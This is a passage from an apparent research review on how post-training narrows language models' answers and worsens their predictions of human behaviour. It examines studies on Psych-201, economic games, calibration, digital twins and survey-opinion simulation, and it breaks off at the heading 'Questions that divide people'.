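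This is good evidence that raters favor probable text, but it doesn't show that their preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates also use log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. A difference of one nat per token adds up to 100 nats over a 100-token answer, so one can't insert 0.57 directly into the exponent. The dataset supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much narrowing it causes.

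Raters' preference for familiar text could still explain why training narrows answers that seem equally good, such as jokes on the same subject. It would also affect any method that learns from raters' choices, including DPO. By GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, a small β makes the problem worse by amplifying whatever preference the raters have. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes leaving the training unchanged and asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, much as Jang and colleagues ask for percentages. This recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing, so much of that variety had evidently survived training in some form.

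### Narrowing before and after preference training

Preference training seems to narrow models further than supervised fine-tuning does. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on summarization and instruction-following, using two base models. RLHF produced less varied answers to the same prompt. On some measures, its answers to different prompts were also more alike, which suggests a general style. But the RLHF models also performed better on unfamiliar prompts, so a developer who stopped after supervised fine-tuning to preserve variety would lose some of that performance.

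Supervised fine-tuning can evidently narrow a model too, without any reward tilt. Mistral 7B's developers describe its post-training as supervised, with no RLHF stage. Yet in Jang and colleagues' tests of drawing from a stated distribution, post-training increased its distance from the target more than it did for Llama 3.1 8B, which went through RLHF. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that supervised training is worse.

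This is also evidence that the reverse KL doesn't cause all of the narrowing. As Korbak and colleagues note, supervised training minimizes the forward KL from its training data, which should make it mass-covering, but it covers only what is in the data. If each prompt comes with a single answer, and a few people or models wrote all the answers in a similar style, even a perfect fit will be narrow. This would explain why the Falcon models predicted ordinary text worse after supervised training alone.

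About 41% of the rise in OLMo 2's distance during post-training came with supervised fine-tuning, 44% with DPO and 15% with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Some of the increase at the supervised fine-tuning stage could have come from the prompt, because Jang and colleagues gave the base model three worked examples and the post-trained models a chat template without examples.

Another of their experiments removes this difference. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the "update", then added different fractions of it back to the base model. Every version received the same prompt with three examples. The update for OLMo 2 covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the one for Qwen2.5 covers all of its post-training. The table gives the average distance from the target and the average probability of the model's favorite answer.

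| Share of the update | OLMo 2: distance | OLMo 2: favorite answer | Qwen2.5: distance | Qwen2.5: favorite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.236 | 40% | 0.198 | 59% |
| 25% | 0.234 | 40% | 0.248 | 61% |
| 50% | 0.254 | 43% | 0.291 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.274 | 46% | 0.379 | 70% |
| 100% (tuned model) | 0.317 | 48% | 0.459 | 85% |
| 125% | 0.410 | 55% | 0.519 | 95% |

With the full update, OLMo 2's distance is 0.317, almost the same as the 0.321 with the chat template, so the prompt explains little of the increase after supervised fine-tuning. The narrowing grows fairly steadily with the size of the update, as one would expect if the update caused it. The last row is weaker evidence, because pushing the weights beyond any that training produced may also damage the model in other ways. That may be why, in OLMo 2, the final quarter adds more distance than the whole released update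 did.

Additional training does not always narrow a model, since Qwen2.5 sampled from stated distributions no less accurately after pretraining on trillions more tokens. But much of that text was code, which on that scale is far more varied than a typical set of assistant answers. A stricter control would be to fine-tune the base model on a small set of similar documents unrelated to instructions. If this increased the distance between the model's samples and the stated distributions as much as supervised fine-tuning does, the narrowness of the data would explain the effect better than its focus on instructions.

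Each OLMo 2 training stage builds on the previous one, so a stage's share of the total rise does not measure its effect alone. Reinforcement learning may add little because little variety remains by then, or because training on checkable tasks affects these answers less. Applying each method separately to the same base model would distinguish these possibilities. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO, allow part of that comparison.

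## Whether overconfidence explains worse predictions in psychology experiments

If post-training only narrowed a model's answers, the model would become too sure of its top-ranked response without changing which response it ranked first. Psychology experiments can show whether anything else changes, because they record what each person did at every step, including mistakes. In 2026, Binz and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind and concluded that overconfidence is not the only cause of the worse predictions.

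### The Psych-201 dataset

Binz and colleagues compared the models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts that researchers contributed after a public call. It holds 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people, about 125 each, and has 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101, Centaur's training data. The organizers had hoped for 100 million choices from nearly a million people, according to *Psych-201*, the project's page for contributors.

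The table shows part of one transcript from the experiment in which participants had to tell English words from other letter strings. The participant had to press E for a word and R for anything else.

| Letters shown | Key pressed | Correct key |
|---|---|---|
| descentmajor | R | R |
| bunkpunk | R | R |
| seaplane | R | E |
| bloodshed | E | E |
| westscheme | R | R |

The participant got "seaplane" wrong, and a model that predicts this person well has to allow for such mistakes. Suppose a base model assigns 85% probability to the correct key on every word, and its post-trained version assigns 95%. The post-trained model has a lower loss when the participant is right (0.05 nats against 0.16), but a higher loss on "seaplane" (3.0 nats against 1.9). Over a long session, the post-trained model predicts worse than the base model if the participant makes mistakes on more than about 9% of the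 words.

Raw losses are hard to compare across experiments, because a key press takes one token and a typed answer may take many. Binz and colleagues therefore divide the difference in average loss by the standard deviation to get Cohen's d for each experiment. They average d over the experiments, so each experiment counts equally however many people took part. A positive value means post-training made the predictions worse.

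### How large the loss is

Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training that lets a model process images.

These effects are small by the usual convention in psychology, where even 0.2 counts as small. If the losses followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the post-trained model exceeds a randomly chosen loss from the base model 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

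This effect is harder to express in nats because Binz and colleagues don't give the standard deviations, or say whether they measure variation between responses or between participants. If the standard deviation is 0.5 nats, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would lower the typical probability of a person's actual response from 50% to about 47%. If it is 1 nat, the probability would fall to about 45%. Oh and Gobet found that a Qwen3 base model predicted eighteen Psych-201 experiments 0.118 nats better than one a tenth its size. Instruction tuning would therefore reduce accuracy about half as much as a tenfold cut in size if the standard deviation is 0.5 nats, and nearly as much if it is 1 nat.

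A loss of this size hardly matters for predicting one person's next key press. It matters more in a simulated experiment, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out as simulated participants are added.

### Newer models and different kinds of experiment

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models has widened with each generation of Qwen. The average effect was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period the base models got better at predicting people.

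Binz and colleagues suggest that developments in post-training are making the divergence from human behavior worse. But the gap between base and post-trained models can also widen because the base model improves more than the post-trained one. Newer assistants could then predict people as well as older ones did, or even slightly better. On the other hand, if Qwen's developers have begun to include instruction data in base training, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, the full effect of assistant training may have grown faster than the measured gap. The trend also comes from only one developer's models.

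The loss appeared in every kind of experiment, but its size varied. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average losses of 0.18 for psycholinguistics, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues attribute the psycholinguistics loss to the fact that base models are meant to model human language. For reasoning, they point out that people rely on shortcuts and have biases. A base model may have learned these, and training for correct answers may then overwrite them.

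The low figure for economic games may combine worse predictions on some games with better predictions on others. Psych-201 includes repeated games, which base models predict better, but also a set of one-shot games on which Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models did better.

### Testing for a changed ranking

In the letter-string example, both models rank the correct key first every time, so they have the same accuracy despite their different losses. If post-trained models were only overconfident, their accuracy on real responses would also match that of the base models.

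Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments in which people chose from a fixed set of options, by measuring how often each model gave its highest probability to the option the person chose. Post-trained models did so less often than their base models in all three families and after every kind of post-training. They must therefore have ranked a different option first in many cases where the base model had been right.

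This could happen in the word task if a participant with a small vocabulary has already rejected several rare words. A base model that picks up this pattern would predict R for the next rare word, while a post-trained model that relies on the dictionary would predict E. Changing the temperature would not correct this. Li and colleagues' Shannon game gave a similar result for ordinary text.

The accuracy test rules out overconfidence as the only cause, but Binz and colleagues do not report how much of the added loss it accounts for. Accuracy could fall slightly while loss rises a lot, mostly because of overconfidence. One could separate overconfidence from other causes by fitting a temperature for each model and experiment on some of the participants, then measuring the loss on the rest. Any remaining gap between the base and post-trained models would have to come from something that adjusting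 the temperature cannot correct.

Accuracy also depends only on the option a model ranks first. If the model swaps its second and third of four options, its log loss may rise while its accuracy stays the same, so a test based on accuracy can miss some changes in ranking.

The test may also be weak evidence about the experiments in which post-training did the most harm. Several of the psycholinguistic tasks let people answer freely, for example with the first word that comes to mind. People give many different answers, so a model that puts most of its probability on one or two will have a high loss even if the answer it ranks highest is the most common one. Overconfidence may well explain more of the loss there than in tasks where people press one of two keys.

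Post-training could also change how a model ranks the answers without changing what it has learned about people, because post-trained models may be biased toward certain letters. According to the contributors' page, researchers should name the options randomly for each participant, so that a letter doesn't always stand for the same choice. A bias toward one letter would then lower accuracy by causing scattered errors. Researchers could measure how much of the drop in accuracy comes from this bias by scoring each transcript several times with the names swapped.

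### Tests with correct answers

On tests of knowledge, by contrast, accuracy rises after post-training, and confidence rises even more. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives to answers and how often those answers are correct. Neither version used a chat template.

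| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error in points, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 6.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 4.3 → 24.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 4.0 → 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 6.2 → 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 10.3 → 22.3 |

Instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen models better at choosing the correct answer here, but Binz and colleagues found that it made models in the same families worse at choosing the answer a person gave in Psych-201. The drop in Psych-201 is therefore unlikely to come from general damage to the models' ability to choose between options.

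School tests fall between these two cases because each question has a correct answer, but researchers can also compare a model's answers with students' answers. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) makes this comparison for 1,053 questions from American school tests and English exams for foreign learners. The largest models put almost all their probability on one option, far more than the students' answers justified. Raising the temperature brought the models closer to the students, and instruction-tuned models then matched the students slightly better than base models did.

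Overconfidence may be most of the problem where most people give the correct answer. But Säuberli and colleagues chose each temperature using the same answers they tested on, so their results are the best that adjusting temperature could achieve. Even then, hardly any model beat a simple rule that gives the correct answer the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. The models could answer many of the questions correctly, but they predicted poorly which questions students would find hard and which wrong answers students would choose.

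### Describing the participant to the model

Binz and colleagues tested whether telling the model whom it is predicting would correct the ranking. They added a short interview before each transcript, with questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. Where the data allowed, they included clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores.

The interviews made almost no difference, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.02 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B to a gain of 0.02 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The result was similar in developmental studies, where age is known to affect behavior. Because base models gained almost nothing either, post-training can't explain the failure.

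One reason may be that such facts reveal little about an individual. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) simulated respondents from the profiles of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, then compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The profiles explained only 19% of the variation in people's real answers, so a model that always gave the average answer for a profile would have a correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) with individuals' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.28 and GPT-5-mini 0.26. Their answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for each profile, at 0.59 and 0.55.

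The Psych-201 transcripts may also make the interview redundant. After seeing a person make twenty choices between gambles, a model has direct evidence of how much risk that person takes, so their age probably adds little. An interview should help most with a participant's first response, so scoring only first responses would test its value more fairly.

Tests with digital twins, which are models given detailed information about one real person, avoid this problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the twins predicted people's responses in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The table compares prompts with different amounts of information. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale.

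| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 earlier questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Demographic facts improved accuracy by about one percentage point, and hundreds of further answers added almost nothing. The correlations rose more, so the extra information helped the model tell people apart slightly better.

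More information can help when it is closer to what the model has to predict. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave models up to several hundred of a person's answers from a long-running German survey, then tested them on 183 other questions from it. Predictions improved with more answers, and the best correlation was 0.59. The test questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt, which probably explains part of the difference from the twins in the 19 new studies.

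A person's behavior in one experiment can also help predict their behavior in another. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict each person's choices in one decision task from their behavior in another. On tasks about risk and delayed rewards, the loss was 0.79 nats when the prompt included the person's own behavior, 0.86 when it included someone else's and 0.89 when it included neither. On tasks that involved learning categories and patterns, including the person's own behavior instead of someone else's lowered the loss by only 0.006 nats.

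Without this training, Qwen3-8B predicted better on some tasks and worse on others when it was shown the person's other choices. Its loss fell from 1.40 to 1.34 nats on tasks about risk and delay, but rose from 1.63 to 1.76 on social tasks such as dividing money. People's behavior evidently contains information about them as individuals, but a general model may need training before it can use that information reliably.

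### Prompt formats and missing base models

The chat template cannot explain the worse predictions, because Binz and colleagues left it out of their main results after finding that it made predictions worse, especially in Qwen3. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template also worsens calibration on MMLU, adding 2.7 points to the average error. In a separate test, models were about 16 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's. This may be one reason the template hurts predictions of people, since it can make a participant's response look like the assistant's own.

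Binz and colleagues checked the template, but not different wordings of the task. In two of Shapira and colleagues' games, base models were still ahead in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do, so wording alone may not remove the gap. But Psych-201 covers far more kinds of task, and changing the wording may have a different effect on some of them.

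Binz and colleagues also scored the reasoning models on the transcripts without letting them reason first. The effect of 0.14 therefore measures how reasoning training changes a model's immediate predictions, and gives little evidence about what the model would predict after reasoning. When Asano and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to reason before predicting, its loss rose in every category of task. On bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, the loss rose from 0.93 to 1.68 nats when the model had to continue a participant's record in the same task.

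The most accurate model that Binz and colleagues tested was the base version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. Its average loss of 1.557 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 21% for each response. Outside researchers can't tell whether post-training worsens the predictions of the strongest commercial models as much as it does those of open models, because they don't have the commercial base versions. The gap between base and post-trained models persisted at every size tested, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models too, but commercial post-training may differ from the open recipes in ways that widen or narrow the gap. The companies could find out by running Psych-201 on their unreleased base models, since the dataset and scoring code are public.

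## Whether the errors lean toward how people are supposed to behave

Shapira and colleagues argue that when post-trained models rank the wrong response first, they lean toward how people are supposed to behave. They distinguish normative prediction, which follows how people should act, from descriptive prediction, which follows how people do act. Suppose a stranger offers you $1 out of $10, and neither of you gets anything if you refuse. According to elementary game theory, you should take the dollar, but many people turn such offers down. Shapira and colleagues think post-training makes models expect the recommended choice.

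### Predicting a player's next decision

Their main data are 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller who value a product differently try to agree on a price. In persuasion, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller's claims about quality. The fourth kind consists of two classic games, each played for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one.

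Suppose Alice and Bob are bargaining over $10,000, and money loses 10% of its value to Bob each round. Alice first offers him $3,500, and he refuses. She turns down his counteroffer, then offers him $4,500 in the third round, which is worth $3,645 to him after two rounds of delay. The prompt contains the rules and the history up to this offer. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 54% and "reject" 36%, rescaling them to sum to 100% gives a 60% chance that Bob accepts.

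In each of the 120 pairs, the model whose predictions correlate better with the players' decisions wins. The pairs come from 23 model families, and each pair could be compared once in each kind of game.

Base models predicted better than post-trained models in 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed the filters, and still did better by about five to one when both models got the same prompt format. They also predicted better when the prompt described the player as selfish, fair-minded or emotional. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

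Some post-trained models' predictions were negatively correlated with people's decisions. In bargaining, the correlation was 0.35 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and −0.36 for the post-trained version. The post-trained version therefore tended to give higher chances of acceptance to the offers that people refused, and a higher temperature would not correct this.

### Where post-trained models win

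The advantage reverses when there is no history of play. The table shows how many comparisons each side won.

| Setting | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
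| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first-round result is clear only in bargaining. In persuasion and negotiation, margins of this size could easily be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

The one-shot games come from *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024). The study generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two options, and a table gives the payoffs for all four combinations. About 4,700 people each played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback between games. Post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models did in all twelve types of game that Shapira and colleagues distinguished, including the prisoner's dilemma.

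For each of these games, Shapira and colleagues also calculated the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium correlated at 0.62 with the share of people who chose each option. The models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at an average of 0.28 before post-training and 0.41 after, and the post-trained model was closer to the equilibrium in 59 of 76 model pairs.

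Shapira and colleagues argue that the reversals count against general forgetting, which should make predictions worse everywhere. They propose instead that preference training moves probability toward behavior that raters approve of, as the reward tilt would. In long games, people bluff, retaliate and protect their reputations. A model that gives these responses too little probability will predict these games badly, but it can still do well on single-move games, where a player has nothing to retaliate against.

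The reversals show that forgetting cannot be the only effect of post-training, but they could occur without any lean toward approved behavior. If post-training made a model lose some information about people but interpret questions better, its predictions would get worse in some settings and better in others.

### Filters and opponents

The margin of nearly ten to one depends on which comparisons count. The 120 pairs and four kinds of game made 480 comparisons possible, and the filters removed just over half of them. Besides the 80% minimum for valid answers, Shapira and colleagues drop a pair if neither model reaches a correlation of 0.3.

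| Filters | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Valid answers only | 284 | 50 | 5.7 |
| Valid answers and correlation | 213 | 22 | 9.7 |

The correlation filter is reasonable, since noise may decide the winner when both models predict badly. It had the greatest effect in persuasion, where it changed the count from 35–17 to 32–4. Base models win more pairs under every choice of filter, but the "nearly ten to one" ratio applies only to pairs in which at least one model predicts fairly well. The evidence is also weaker than 120 independent tests would provide, because 32 of the pairs are Qwen models and a few pairs share a model.

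In the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, people played against language models, though nobody told them so. In the repeated classic games, they knew that the opponent might be artificial. Their decisions are real, but they were responding to offers and messages that another person might not have sent. The messages do not explain the base models' advantage, since base models won 76 to 7 in bargaining games without messages and 64 to 2 in those with them. A post-trained model might still misread the history because a similar model wrote half of it. It is not known whether the result holds when people play each other.

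### Doubts about the reversals

The lotteries are weak evidence of a lean toward textbook behavior, because they have no textbook answer. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025), people chose between options that a language model had described in words, without amounts or probabilities. In one example, option A always pays 1, while option B has a 23% chance of paying 5 and otherwise pays 2. Anyone who sees the numbers should take B, since even its worse outcome beats A. But the descriptions present A as consistent and B as exciting for people who like risk, so choosing A is sensible. Marantz and Plonsky point out that almost any choice can count as rational in this format.

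An improved ability to interpret the question explains the lottery results at least as well. Post-training raised Llama 3.1 8B's correlation with people's choices from 0.19 to 0.67, but lowered Qwen2 72B's from 0.81 to 0.72. Among the 32 Qwen pairs, the base model had the higher correlation in 21 and the post-trained model in 8, with three ties. Post-training seems to help most when the base model interprets the descriptions poorly, and to make predictions somewhat worse when the base model already predicts well.

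The one-shot games do have a textbook answer, Nash equilibrium, but it describes people less well than the correlation of 0.62 suggests. Zhu and colleagues score theories on a scale where 0% means random guessing and 100% means matching a neural network trained on the choices. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model of a cautious player who makes some mistakes and treats the opponent's move as random scored 82%.

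The two theories often recommend the same option, but not always. Suppose option A pays you 40 if your opponent plays C and 10 if your opponent plays D, while option B pays 20 either way. If you treat the opponent's move as a coin flip, A looks better, with an average of 25. But if the opponent always earns more from D, you choose B in equilibrium. A post-trained model that averaged each row of the payoff table would predict many people correctly and, because the theories often agree, would also look close to equilibrium. One could distinguish averaging from equilibrium play by comparing the models' predictions only in games where the theories disagree.

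Familiarity with the games could also have helped the post-trained models. Shapira and colleagues note that one-shot games are standard textbook examples, so post-training may reinforce answers the model has seen many times. Zhu and colleagues drew their payoffs at random, so a model is unlikely to have memorized particular games, but it could still recognize a prisoner's dilemma and recall the usual advice.

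The correlations for individual pairs raise a more serious doubt. Shapira and colleagues' appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices in the one-shot games, and none is higher than 0.16, before or after post-training. No pair would have met the threshold of 0.3 used for the repeated games. The low correlations are also hard to reconcile with the equilibrium result. If the post-trained models and people agreed only because both followed the equilibrium, their correlation should be about 0.41 × 0.62, or 0.25. A mismatch between the order of the options in the prompts and in the human data could produce correlations near zero, or the appendix may contain an error. Until someone resolves this, the first round of bargaining is better evidence for the reversal than the one-shot games, even though the margin is larger in the one-shot games.

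### Textbook behavior and approved behavior

"Normative" behavior here can mean either what best serves a player's own interests, which is game theory's standard, or the fairness and cooperation that raters tend to approve of. The two sometimes conflict, as in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where betrayal is best for the player but raters tend to approve of cooperation. A model can't lean toward both in such a game, and a count of wins doesn't show which way it leans.

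The dictator game separates the two standards. One player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A purely self-interested player gives nothing. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions from 94 such experiments and asked how 1,000 people would choose. GPT-4 predicted that people would give away 42.4% of the money on average, but they gave 30.6%. Where the researchers had the full distribution, GPT-4 predicted that 22% of people would give nothing and 22% would give everything, while the real figures were 35% and 8.5%.

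GPT-4 therefore predicts that people are more generous, and further from textbook self-interest, than they are. Capraro and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have caused this error, but they had no base version of GPT-4 to compare, and the model's optimistic view of people could also come from the text it was trained on.

When models predict choices between gambles, their errors lean toward textbook rationality instead. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems with stated amounts and probabilities. One simple rational rule is to choose the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule. The table shows how the models' predictions changed when they reasoned step by step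 before answering.

| Model | Correlation with the rational rule, direct → reasoning | Correlation with people, direct → reasoning | Mean squared error, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 → 0.57 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.128 → 0.197 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.114 → 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.137 → 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.199 → 0.164 |

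With reasoning, all four models predicted that people would follow the rule more closely than people actually do. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Without reasoning, the same models followed the rule less closely than people did. This limits how far the study supports Shapira and colleagues, who read the models' probabilities without letting them reason first. Liu and colleagues also did not compare base and post-trained versions, so the excess rationality could come from pretraining on carefully edited text, from post-training, or from working out the expected values.

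These studies do suggest a reason human feedback might reward such predictions, which is that people also overestimate how rational others are. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants saw 47 choices between sets of candies or electric shocks and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for one item. Their rankings closely matched those that follow from assuming the chooser is nearly rational. With reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings of the candy choices correlated with theirs at 0.97. A rater with the same expectations may therefore find an overly rational prediction more convincing than an accurate one. The studies did not measure whether raters prefer such predictions.

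### Why Psych-201 shows harm in every domain

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain of Psych-201, which includes risky choices and the same one-shot and repeated classic games. This is puzzling if post-training helps with one-shot games and lotteries. Gains on some games and losses on others may partly cancel in the averages, but two differences in method could also produce opposite results on the same games.

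The first is the score, because correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the human choices, not whether they are too extreme. Suppose 70% of people choose A in half of the games and 30% do in the rest. A model that predicts 95% and 5% has a perfect correlation with these shares, but its expected log loss is 0.93 nats, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. A base model whose predictions scattered loosely around 70% and 30% would have a lower correlation but a much better log loss.

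The gambling results show this happening with real predictions. In three of the four models, reasoning raised both the correlation with people and the mean squared error, which does penalize extreme predictions. Part of the increase in error came from the procedure, because Liu and colleagues averaged many direct answers from those three models but took only one reasoned answer per problem. They took only one after finding that the reasoned answers did not vary, so the predictions would have been all or nothing even with averaging.

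Group averages add to this effect. In the one-shot games and lotteries, Shapira and colleagues compared the models with the share of people choosing each option, which hides differences between individuals, while Binz and colleagues scored every individual response. But scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because post-trained models were also less accurate on Psych-201, and more extreme predictions alone would not lower accuracy.

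The second difference is that Psych-201 gives the model a record of each person's earlier choices, while Shapira and colleagues' one-shot comparison did not. By the twentieth one-shot game in Psych-201, the model's input includes that person's previous nineteen choices. If the person always picks the row with the largest possible payoff, a base model that detects this habit can predict the next choice, while a post-trained model that works out the best move from the payoff table will often predict it wrongly.

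This suggests a simpler explanation for both studies, that post-trained models make less use of what a person has already done. They would then do well in the first round and on isolated questions, fall behind as a game goes on, and do worse across Psych-201, where nearly every response follows earlier ones. This explanation doesn't require the models to prefer approved or textbook behavior, although they could also have that preference. The main evidence for it is their closer match to equilibrium, but they might match equilibrium more closely because they read the payoff table better.

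Removing the history would test this account. Shapira and colleagues tried one prompt without the dialogue, but at most five pairs in any kind of game still passed their filters. Another test would be to replace a player's history with another player's, which would keep the format intact. The base models' advantage should then shrink sharply if it came from following the individual, but much of it should remain if it came from expecting less rational or less cooperative behavior in general.

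## Whether sampling answers or asking for percentages predicts survey opinion better

Most of the games that Shapira and colleagues studied gave the model a record of what each player had already done. Surveys often provide no such record, and researchers mostly want to know what share of a population gives each answer. An early study of this task, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), found that models trained on human feedback were less accurate than base models. The study compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center questions. It used the token probabilities of the answer options and scored the match on a scale where 1 is perfect.

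OpenAI's base model davinci scored between 0.77 and 0.79 on how well it matched the opinions of five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. A later model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored 0.66 for very conservative people and 0.72 for liberals. It matched both groups less well than davinci did, but the drop was smaller for liberals. Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift toward people who are liberal, educated and wealthy, which in the case of liberals means a smaller loss of accuracy rather than a gain.

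Much of the loss probably came from models concentrating their probability on one answer, since text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option more than 99%. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so the loss was not inevitable. The companies published little about how they made these models, so the base and tuned models compared may differ in more than post-training. Measuring token probabilities also put post-trained models at a disadvantage, so the study could not show whether they had lost information about public opinion or just no longer expressed it in single answers.

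### Matched pairs tested with both methods

Grief-Albert and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from the effect of the method by having both versions of three open-weight models do both tasks. They used 59 questions about economic inequality that Pew asked in September 2019, each with four possible answers. The models predicted the answers of the general public and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with high incomes, and Protestants. For sampling, each model gave 100 replies per question. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers.

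| Model | Sampling answers, base → post-trained | Describing the distribution, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 → 0.458 | 0.236 → 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 → 0.372 | 0.278 → 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 → 0.427 | 0.223 → 0.185 |

The base model sampled more accurately in all 21 comparisons (three model pairs across seven populations). Post-trained models described the distribution more accurately in 14 of the 21, though by smaller margins.

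Someone who only wants the percentages can compare the best option from each method. In the two larger pairs, the post-trained model's stated percentages were closer to the real answers than the base model's samples. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the base model's samples were closer, with a distance of 0.248 against 0.285. The small post-trained model estimated the general public's answers well (0.175) but those of very liberal and very conservative people badly (0.387 and 0.370). Asking for percentages therefore seems to need a fairly capable model. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average distance of 0.142 when asked for percentages.

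By total variation distance, which treats all wrong answers alike, the base models' samples were barely better than an even split between the four answers, which would score 0.271. Grief-Albert and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the answer scale the probability has to move. By this measure, the base version of Olmo 3 32B scored 0.443 when sampled, much better than the 0.582 for an even split, so its errors were mostly near misses. The post-trained version scored 0.643 when sampled and 0.347 when asked for percentages.

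Some of the gap between the methods is random noise. On a question that splits people 40/30/20/10, even a perfect simulator sampled 100 times would be off from the true split by an average distance of about 0.07. This noise affects both the base and post-trained versions of a model, so it can't explain why sampling worked better with the base models.

The wording of the prompts may explain a little of it. For the six groups, post-trained models were asked for "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", which could be read as a request for the typical answer. For the general public, they were asked for the full range of American opinion. The smaller Olmo model did better with that wording (0.290), but Olmo 3 32B did not (0.429).

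The matched pairs also show that base models can describe opinion almost as well as post-trained ones, which Jang and colleagues' survey test of GPT-4o could not show. Much of a post-trained model's knowledge of opinion must therefore come from pretraining.

### Questions that divide people

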